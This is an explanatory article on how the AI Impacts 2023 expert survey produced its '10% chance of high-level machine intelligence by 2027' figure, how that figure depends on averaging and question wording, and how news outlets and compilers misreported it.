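# The AI Impacts survey's "10% by 2027" forecast and the claim that experts expect AGI by 2027

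## What did the survey ask, and what does "10% by 2027" mean?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring poll that asks AI researchers how soon machines will reach various abilities and what might follow. It is run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the October 2023 edition, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some people have reported the 10% figure as a finding that experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with something like human breadth of ability, by 2027. This is a misreading, because a 10% chance of reaching HLMI by 2027 means a 90% chance of not reaching it by then.

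### Who answered

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the 2023 survey, as well as the 2016 and 2022 editions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The survey ran from 5 October, when the first advance notices went out, to 24 October 2023. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 edition, which went only to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, had 738 respondents.

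A 15% response rate is ordinary for an email survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology (2025). The response rate matters less than whether the people who replied think differently from those who did not. To reduce that risk, the team paid each respondent $50, sent at least four reminders, and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

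Afterwards, they also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Citation count made no significant difference to when people expected HLMI, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply (84% of the average rate), so a balanced sample would probably have produced a slightly earlier forecast. Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample either, since only 7.6% of respondents said that they had given "a great deal" of thought to the timing of HLMI. These checks cover only traits that the team could look up or ask about, so they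 cannot show what the 85% who did not reply believed. Still, Grace and colleagues found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much.

The HLMI forecast, which includes the 2027 figure, rests on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. To keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Another 774 answers went into a related forecast, for what AI Impacts calls full automation of labor (FAOL). On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so skipping explains little of the gap between those numbers and the total. Because the selection was random, the 1,714 should represent the whole group of respondents about as well as any sample of that size could.

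### What counts as high-level machine intelligence

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption.

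"Every task" has no exemption for physical work. Machines that could write any program and argue any lawsuit would still fall short if people remained better at wiring a house or repairing a roof, so HLMI calls for very capable robots as well as very capable software. That is a demanding addition. In another part of the same survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home, given the information a human electrician would have, and their combined forecast did not reach even odds for 17 years. (Some respondents may have overlooked the physical side of "every task", a possibility that bears on how much the wording matters.)

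The machines must also be both better and cheaper than people. A system that diagnoses illness more accurately than any doctor but costs more to run than a doctor's salary would not meet the definition, and neither would a cheap system that is only as good as a person. "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs a human partner to reach that standard.

However, the survey's definition of HLMI requires only feasibility, not adoption, which makes it easier to meet. HLMI could exist while nearly everyone still had a job, for example because firms were slow to adopt it or the law forbade them to. A forecast of HLMI by some year is therefore not a forecast of mass unemployment by that year.

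The last condition makes the 10% a conditional probability. Respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by a certain time if no major disruption, such as a large war, badly sets back science. Anyone who thinks such a disruption is possible and likely to slow AI down should put the unconditional chance of HLMI by 2027 a little lower than the conditional one.

The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) sounds similar. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when this is true of all occupations. Again, automation only has to be feasible. Yet respondents gave far later dates for occupations than for tasks, and it is still unclear why.

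AGI has no agreed definition, and the survey's timing questions did not use the term. Many of the meanings people give it are less demanding than the survey's definition of HLMI. HLMI is also used more loosely elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as an electrician's. A system that could do everything a person can do at a computer, but no physical work, would count as AGI for many people but not as HLMI in the 2023 survey. Replacing "HLMI" with "AGI" in a headline therefore changes the claim, even if the probability is reported correctly. The same researchers might well have given an earlier date for a computer-only milestone, but we can't tell from their HLMI forecast.

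### The dates

| Milestone | Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| HLMI (every task) | 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2022 | 2050 | 2164 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2023 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. In the six years before that, the 50% date had moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. AI researchers already gave HLMI a small chance of arriving within a few years when they were surveyed in 2016. Grace and colleagues report that the 10% date in that survey was 2025, two years earlier than in 2023.

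In the FAOL rows, respondents who considered occupations instead of tasks did not reach a combined 10% until 2037, so their combined chance for 2027 was below 10%.

### A chance, a share of experts and an expected date

"10% by 2027" is the average probability that respondents gave to HLMI by 2027, not the share of experts who expect it. Each respondent gave their own probabilities, and AI Impacts averaged the resulting curves into one, which it calls the aggregate forecast. An average of 10% could come from ten respondents who each put the chance at 10%, in which case none of them would expect HLMI by 2027. It could also come from one respondent who is certain of it and nine who rule it out, in which case one in ten would expect it. The average alone therefore can't show what share of researchers expect HLMI by 2027.

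The actual answers lay somewhere between these extremes and varied widely. When AI Impacts announced the results, it said that individuals "disagreed a lot". The respondents seem to have known this. Of the 671 asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Writing "experts expect" without a number suggests a consensus that did not exist for any date.

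The other common mistake is to treat the 10% date as the expected date. The aggregate forecast gives, for each future year, the chance that HLMI will have arrived *by* then. That chance reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. If a writer must name one year in which these researchers "expected" HLMI, 2047 is the defensible choice. The corresponding year for the automation of every occupation is 2116.

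A date by which HLMI is given a 10% chance of arriving should usually pass without it. The 10% date from the 2016 survey, 2025, passed without HLMI, but this doesn't discredit the forecasters, who had thought that outcome likely. For the same reason, the absence of HLMI at the end of 2027 would be very weak evidence that the 2023 respondents were wrong.

### Where the year comes from

The 2023 survey did not ask respondents about the year 2027. It reused, almost unchanged, the questionnaire from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which asks, "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and provides a box for a number of years. Half of the people asked about HLMI in 2023 answered in this form. The other half estimated how likely HLMI was in 10, 20 and 40 years, so the nearest date they considered was 2033.

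The survey team calculated the calendar years by adding the forecast number of years to the year of the survey. In 2023 the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 24 years, which gives 2047, and 10% after about four years, which gives 2027. When a respondent entered a year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the team subtracted 2023 from it. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) shows the same conversion, reporting 37 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and giving the year as 2059. A footnote in the preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that small later changes to the code and data cleaning moved that year to 2060. "By 2027" therefore means roughly four years from October 2023, which is around autumn 2027 rather than New Year's Day, though the figure is too coarse to support an argument about months.

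### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues do not present any of these dates as reliable. They point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will affect how AI develops. Specialists in other fields have often made poor predictions about their own subjects. The argument for asking AI researchers anyway is that they know the technology and have watched it develop, and that the average of many rough guesses is sometimes fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not. In the methodology FAQ, Grace asks readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

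*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds two reasons for caution about these forecasts. People who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to become AI researchers, and even a perfect response rate would not correct for that. Forecasters have also tended to predict AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, although the evidence for this pattern comes from a limited set of predictions. The 2023 survey's forecast of a 50% chance within 24 years fits this pattern, but the earlier forecasts of 45 years in 2016 and 37 years in 2022 do not.

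## How was the 10% calculated, and how much does it depend on the wording?

The survey team got the 10% by turning each person's answers into a probability curve and averaging the curves. The result depends partly on how the curves are averaged and even more on how the questions are worded.

### From three answers to one curve

Each person who received the HLMI question supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they filled in numbers of years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they filled in probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last interval was 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that results would stay comparable.)

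Each person's three points leave most years without a probability, so the team fitted a gamma curve to their answers to fill in the rest. This standard statistical curve starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers controlling its shape. The fitting procedure finds the two numbers that minimize the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over the three points, where *p* is the respondent's probability and *q* is the curve's probability for the same year.

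The team then averaged the probabilities on the 1,714 curves for each year to produce the aggregate forecast. The average for 2027 was about 10%. For people in the fixed-years framing, the 2027 value is entirely interpolated, so it depends on the path of a gamma curve between zero at the time of the survey and their answer for 2033.

A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, found that the fit was extremely poor in more than 15% of cases, with the worst misses at the 10% or 90% point and never at the 50% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet the average hardly changed when Adamczewski tried several other standard curves, or more flexible ones of his own design that pass through all three points.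 He does not fully understand why, but he suggests that the acceptable fits, which were the majority, may have outweighed the bad ones. His comparison covers the whole curve, so the 10% date could still move by a year or so, but the choice of curve is not the main source of uncertainty.

### Why the average reaches 10% before the typical respondent

Using the mean matters more. If nine researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%, the mean is (9 × 1% + 91%) ÷ 10 = 10%, while the median, the middle answer, is 1%. If the nine instead say 0.01%, a hundred times lower, the mean only falls to 9.1%. Because probabilities can't go below zero, doubters can lower a low average only slightly, while one confident person can raise it a lot.

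The real answers were skewed in the same direction, but less so. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent expected the chance of HLMI to reach 10% in 5 years, or 2028. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 10 years, or by 2033. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027, earlier than either median, because some respondents gave much higher early probabilities. Adamczewski's tables show that about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 10% within two years. In the fixed-years group, about 15% put the chance by 2033 at 50% or more, which helped raise the mean for that year to 18.3%, compared with a median of 10%.

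The same tables give a rough idea of how many researchers expected HLMI by 2027. In the fixed-probabilities group, which gave the earlier dates, about 15% thought HLMI was at least as likely as not by 2030. The share who thought so for 2027 cannot have been larger, and was probably a good deal smaller.

Adamczewski found that for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey, the mean probability is higher than the median in the early years and lower in later years. A forecast based on medians would therefore put HLMI by 2027 at less than 10%.

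Adamczewski still considers the mean a reasonable option. He prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to strong doubt. For two forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean is still 5.05%, but the other method gives 1.0%. He could not use it here because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can make the whole result zero. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities also fails, because the survey team recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for when HLMI becomes 90% likely is therefore about 457,000 years.

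### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two framings produced very different forecasts. When Grace and colleagues averaged the curves within each group, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. A person with a settled view of the future should give roughly the same curve in either framing, and the two groups should have held much the same views because the survey team assigned people to them at random.

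The raw medians, which don't involve fitting or averaging curves, also differ. The median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance in 20 years, while the median respondent given fixed years gave a 50% chance within 40 years.

This is a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers even though the subject is the same. It also appeared in the 2016 survey. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that when respondents were asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 40 years, but when respondents were asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The same effect had appeared in earlier trials with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so it is not limited to AI researchers.

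Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The published 10% date of 2027 therefore falls between the earlier date from the fixed-probabilities answers and the later date from the fixed-years answers.

### Tasks or occupations

Asking about occupations (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) had a much larger effect, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116.

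The HLMI and FAOL dates should be close. A surgeon's job is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. If anything, FAOL should come first, because some tasks are not part of any job. Grace made this point about the 2016 results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, gives 45 years until a 50% chance of HLMI but 122 years for FAOL. FAOL has come more than 60 years after HLMI in all three surveys.

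The raw answers show how much this matters for near dates. The table converts the medians in Adamczewski's report into calendar years.

| Question | Framing | Median respondent gives 10% by | Median respondent gives 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 2028 | 2043 |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 2033 | 2063 |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 2063 | 2093 |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 2073 | after 2073 |

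At least half of the respondents asked about FAOL in the fixed-years framing put the chance by 2033 at zero. The aggregate forecast for FAOL still reaches 10% in 2037, decades before the median respondent in either framing does, because a minority who gave high probabilities pulled the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found large clusters of forecasts near 0% and near 100%, so hardly any respondents gave a forecast close to the average for those years.

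The two sets of questions also differed in ways other than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for that too. Thinking through these hard cases may have made them more cautious.

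Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have interpreted the questions differently. Some may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, even though they were asked to consider only feasibility. But Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

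In *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee considers explanations for the gap between the two forecasts and finds none fully satisfactory. Disruption is unconvincing because it would have to hold AI back for decades, and most respondents probably did not read the instructions that closely. The writer's best guess is that the gap comes from how people imagine a "task". They may think of something narrow and well specified, whereas a job also involves vague responsibilities. The examples may have encouraged this, since HLMI respondents had first considered four tasks from a list of 39, and the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were later than those for any task on the list. The essay proposes checking whether people who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI, and asking the same people both questions.

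If many respondents pictured narrow tasks, or only mental ones, the 10% figure for 2027 is partly a forecast of something easier than HLMI as the survey defined it, and their estimate for the full definition would have been lower.

### Combining the two questions

Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight. Using medians and his more flexible curves, the pooled forecast gives machines a 20% chance of being able to do all human work by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 17 years earlier. He gives no pooled figure for 2027, but given the medians in the table, it would almost certainly be well below 10%.

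He also reports how widely individual forecasts varied. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts can be misleading here, because it is a confidence interval. It shows how precisely the sample measures the average, and with enough respondents it would be narrow however much they disagreed. Some of the spread from 1% to 60% exists because people answered different wordings of the question, not because they disagreed about AI.

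Pooling is right only if respondents understood the two questions as being about the same event. If they took "every task" to mean mental work and "every occupation" to include physical work, the pooled date averages forecasts for two different things. Adamczewski supports pooling because Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot, and because publishing two separate results lets readers pick the one they like. He has only "moderate" confidence in this choice.

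The later dates are also weaker evidence than the earlier ones. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that the fixed-years questions covered no more than 50 years ahead, so any date after 2100 is an extrapolation. The fitted curves also rise towards 100% whatever the respondent believes, which assumes that full automation will happen eventually. The paper would round "2116" to "maybe never".

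### Do answers this unstable tell us anything?

Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the survey's forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change of wording can move the answer by decades, the answer to any one wording is not a reliable guide to when HLMI will arrive. They cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which asked members of the public to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. A sceptic could conclude that most of the AI researchers surveyed had no real forecast in mind and made up a number to suit the question.

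That is probably largely true, but the answers could still contain information. We know the size of the framing effects only because the team assigned wordings at random. A survey with a single wording would have had the same problem without revealing it. Random assignment can't show which wording produces the most accurate answers, but it does show how much a conclusion depends on the wording, and some conclusions depend on it much less than others.

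The change since 2022 should depend less on the wording than the dates themselves do. Both surveys used the same wordings, so any bias from the wording should affect both years and largely cancel out when we compare them. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the change within the fixed-probabilities framing, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers, and found shifts of about 12 years for HLMI and 38 years for FAOL. Both shifts were statistically significant, although the FAOL estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 13 to 62 years. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this doesn't explain the shift in HLMI dates, because respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as the others. If respondents had been picking numbers at random, the two forecasts would have been unlikely to move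 so clearly in the same direction.

This shows that researchers' views changed after an eventful year in AI, but not that the new views are more accurate. The FAOL forecast is also erratic. Between 2016 and 2022, its 50% date moved more than 25 years further into the future, while the HLMI date barely changed.

The survey also included an indirect measure of timing. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each respondent reported, the median time until their area reached human level would be 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, which gives a weak reason to take the HLMI forecast more seriously. The support is weak because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines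 could do every task.

Pooling helps too, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But it doesn't correct errors that all the wordings share, such as a tendency among AI researchers to be too optimistic or too cautious.

The instability therefore rules out precise claims about when researchers expected full automation, whether the date is 2047, 2073 or 2116. The claim that most of them thought it unlikely by 2027 is much less affected. The median respondent gave at most a 10% chance by 2028 in all four combinations of question and framing. The published 10% is also towards the high end of what the answers support. It would be lower if it were based on medians, used only the fixed-years answers or included the answers about occupations. Averaging only the fixed-probabilities answers about HLMI would raise it, but the resulting curve still does not reach 50% until 2040.

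## How was the figure retold, and where did the retellings go wrong?

Several news outlets reported the 2027 figure correctly after the preprint appeared in January 2024. VentureBeat reported that, if science continues undisrupted, the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It also gave the later dates for occupations and included the survey team's warning that AI researchers are not unusually skilled at forecasting. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* included the same condition and all four dates. When the journal version came out in October 2025, the payments news site PYMNTS used the 50% date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

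The press focused more on another result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. There are fewer errors about timing, and they differ from one another.

### A chance reported as a share of people

*AI pros are increasingly uneasy*, an article on the Norwegian technology site cw.no, gave as a key finding that "10% fear machines could surpass human capability in all tasks within three years" and that 50% see this as likely by 2047. Both numbers are average probabilities in the survey, not shares of respondents. The article isn't alarmist about the near future, though. It opens by asking whether machines could exceed human ability in every task within three years and answers "Probably not", and it later correctly describes the 2047 figure as a 50% chance.

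The 10% figure is wrong however one reads "fear" and "could". If the phrase means giving HLMI a serious chance by 2027, the share was probably much larger, since at least half of the respondents who were asked for dates thought the chance would reach 10% by 2028. If it means thinking HLMI at least as likely as not by 2027, the share was probably smaller, since only about 10% of the experts thought so even for 2030. Another 18% did not expect HLMI until after 2100. "Fear" is also an addition, since the timing question was about when HLMI would be feasible, not whether it would be welcome. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones.

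The mistake is easy to make because the average chance of HLMI by 2027 and the share of experts who gave it even odds by 2030 are both about 10%. Anyone who half remembers both figures could wrongly conclude that 10% of experts expect HLMI by 2027.

VentureBeat made the opposite mistake with a different result, presenting the view of a large minority, or at most about half, as the view of the whole group. It reported that respondents saw "at least a 10% chance" of advanced AI causing severe disempowerment or even human extinction. But between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance that high, depending on the question, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. As in the Norwegian article, a more accurate version appears further down.

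### The wrong date moved

TIME magazine's September 2024 profile of the survey's lead author, *Katja Grace* (Pillay, 2024), reported a 10% chance of machines outperforming people in "almost every task" by 2027, and called this "a decade earlier than was estimated in the previous survey". But the 10% date had moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date had moved by more than a decade.

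The confusion probably comes from the preprint's abstract, where Grace and colleagues give both dates in one sentence and then say that "the latter estimate" is 13 years earlier than in 2022. A reader who misses "latter" could think the 2027 date moved by 13 years. This mistake is easier to make with the journal version, where they removed "latter" and put "13 years earlier" straight after the two dates, so the sentence alone doesn't show which date it describes. Alternatively, Pillay may have mixed up the two milestones, since the 10% date for occupations did move 13 years, from 2050 to 2037.

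The mistaken ten-year jump in the 10% date suggests that researchers had only just begun to take HLMI within a few years seriously. In fact, they had given it a small chance since at least 2016.

"Almost every task" is a smaller error, but it removes the hardest part of the definition. Someone could reasonably expect machines to outperform people at 95% of tasks many years before they manage the last few. Pillay also describes the milestone as the point when AI might "replace every working individual", although the survey asked only whether machines could do the work. The profile keeps the 10% and the condition that science progresses smoothly, but it leaves out 2047, so 2027 is the only date it gives for the milestone.

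### An average turned into a deadline

The most serious documented error concerns 2040 rather than 2027. Live Science's 2025 article *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* said the survey of 2,778 scientists "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest".

The survey gave no latest date. Among people asked for dates, the average forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040. Among people asked for probabilities, the average was 35% for 2043, so it was lower for 2040. Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined chance of roughly 40% by 2040, so respondents as a group thought HLMI more likely to arrive after 2040 than before it. Adamczewski reports that the published HLMI curve does not reach 80% until 2110, so even a loose version of "at the latest" would need a date in the next century.

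Live Science was summarizing *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, a web page by Cem Dilmegani, an analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple, who had compiled more than 8,000 predictions about AGI. The article used a version from February 2025. In the May 2025 version, Dilmegani wrote that HLMI "is estimated to occur until 2040", presumably meaning "by 2040". He gave no probability for that date, though his entry for the 2022 survey gives a 50% chance by 2059. If the February wording was similar, Live Science had a date with no probability and an unclear "until", and "at the latest" was an understandable guess.

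Dilmegani does not explain where 2040 came from. It matches the year the forecast reached 50% among people asked for dates, so he may have mistaken that group's result for the overall result. That would explain the year but not why the probability is missing.

Dilmegani has since corrected the entry. The November 2026 version of *AGI/Singularity* gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. He also changed his overall summary of the surveys, which now says that most put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061, instead of between 2040 and 2061.

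Pages like this are prone to such errors because they reduce each source to a year on a timeline. One entry was a 20-year forecast by Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory. Winston had said he would name that figure only if forced to, "with a knife at my throat". In 2021 a reader pointed out that the forecast looked like a joke, and Dilmegani agreed that he should have read the source more carefully.

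The November 2026 page may also count the survey twice. Dilmegani says a 2025 report from MIT gives a 50% chance of several general milestones, such as "broad reasoning", by 2028, and projects that machines may surpass people at all economically valuable tasks by around 2047. Both dates match the survey's abstract, but the abstract's 2028 milestones are specific jobs, such as building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model. The match could be a coincidence, but if the figures come from the survey, the retelling replaced those specific jobs with general abilities.

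### Has anyone made the full claim?

No established English-language outlet appears to have reported that this survey shows experts expecting AGI by 2027. A handful of web and news searches found the partial errors described above, but not that claim. The claim may well circulate in speeches, social media posts and articles in other languages, which such searches can easily miss.

A writer could arrive at "experts expect AGI by 2027" without inventing anything, by shortening an accurate sentence like VentureBeat's in ways that others already have. Pillay left out the 2047 figure, Dilmegani left out the probability, and Live Science left out the condition about science and wrote "AGI" where the survey had asked about every task. Making all of these changes to the 2027 figure would produce the full claim.

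People could also arrive at the claim that experts expect AGI by 2027 by mixing up sources, since that year features prominently in other forecasts. *Timelines to AGI*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, cites the forecasting site Metaculus for a 50% chance of a "weak AGI" by 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed scenario for that year in *AI 2027*. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. A reader who remembers a very large survey of experts and the year 2027 might combine the two.

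Headlines can also leave a false impression without containing a false statement. "AI could outperform humans at everything by 2027, researchers say" is a defensible summary of a 10% chance, but it would be equally defensible if the chance were 1%. Many headlines about AI timelines use this form. Live Science wrote that AGI "could now arrive as early as 2026", a date that came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and not from any survey. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the defense news site Defense One, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "Could" and "may" mean that an expert has not ruled something out, but many readers will think the expert expects it.

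### Which forecast do scholars cite?

Academic authors have also been selective, though less obviously. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven of them reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these, including works on philosophy, law and economics, gave only the HLMI forecast, and the seventh also gave the much later FAOL forecast. Of the other 13, eleven gave no numbers, one mentioned only extinction risk, and one mentioned two of the individual tasks.

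Seven works are too few to measure how common it is to cite only HLMI. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. They were instead taken in the order Google Scholar listed them, and all date from 2024. The count also doesn't record which HLMI date each work quoted, so it is not evidence that scholars repeat the 2027 figure in particular.

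Citing only the HLMI forecast makes researchers seem more confident of early automation than they were. That forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2047, but answers to a very similar question about occupations, put to the same population, reach it in 2116. Citing only HLMI is not an error in itself, since more than twice as many people answered that question as answered the one about occupations, and the abstract presents it first.

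Adamczewski thinks publishing the two forecasts separately encourages this. He expects one headline result to spread furthest whatever the survey team does. He advises against quoting only the 50% year and suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates of his pooled forecast (2048 and 2103) instead.

### Should 2027 have been in the abstract?

Grace and colleagues put the 10% date in the preprint's abstract and kept it in the journal version. If they had given only 2047, few people outside the field would have connected the survey with 2027.

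The 10% figure is worth including because a one-in-ten chance of machines outperforming people at everything within about four years would matter a great deal to governments and companies, even though it probably won't happen. A summary that gave only the 50% date would omit that chance. Adamczewski's suggested wording also omits it, since it gives no forecast for any year before 2048.

The abstract also includes the context missing from the faulty retellings. The sentence with the 10% figure begins with the condition about science and ends with the 50% chance by 2047. The much later forecast for occupations follows soon after. A journalist who copied these sentences would report the result correctly, as VentureBeat and The Decoder did.

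However, the abstract gives an early date (2027) and a middle date (2047) for HLMI, but no late one. A hurried reader could take these as the two ends of a range, although the forecast puts half of the probability after 2047. Adding that the chance of HLMI reaches 80% only in 2110 would have made that misreading much less likely.

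## Who does forecast AGI by 2027, and how does the survey look at the end of 2026?

Some well-known people forecast AGI, or something close to it, for 2027. Their forecasts are separate from the 2023 survey, and most concern milestones easier to reach than HLMI. A larger expert panel still gave much later dates in spring 2026. Since then, AI has completed one of the survey's hardest tasks, more than twenty years before the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance.

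### Forecasts that name 2027

In January 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to that report in the introduction to *AI 2027*, where they write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years. Amodei's reported statement gives no probability and doesn't specify the tasks on which AI would surpass humans. The five-year prediction extends to 2030 if counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

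*AI 2027* describes a more specific scenario, in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence, all during 2027. Its authors could consider 2027 the most likely year and still have later medians, because the chance of AGI by the end of the most likely year can be below 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

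The authors' medians were similarly spread out. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the others had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

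Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its dates several times since. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By April the group's dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

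The clearest forecast for 2027 is from November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

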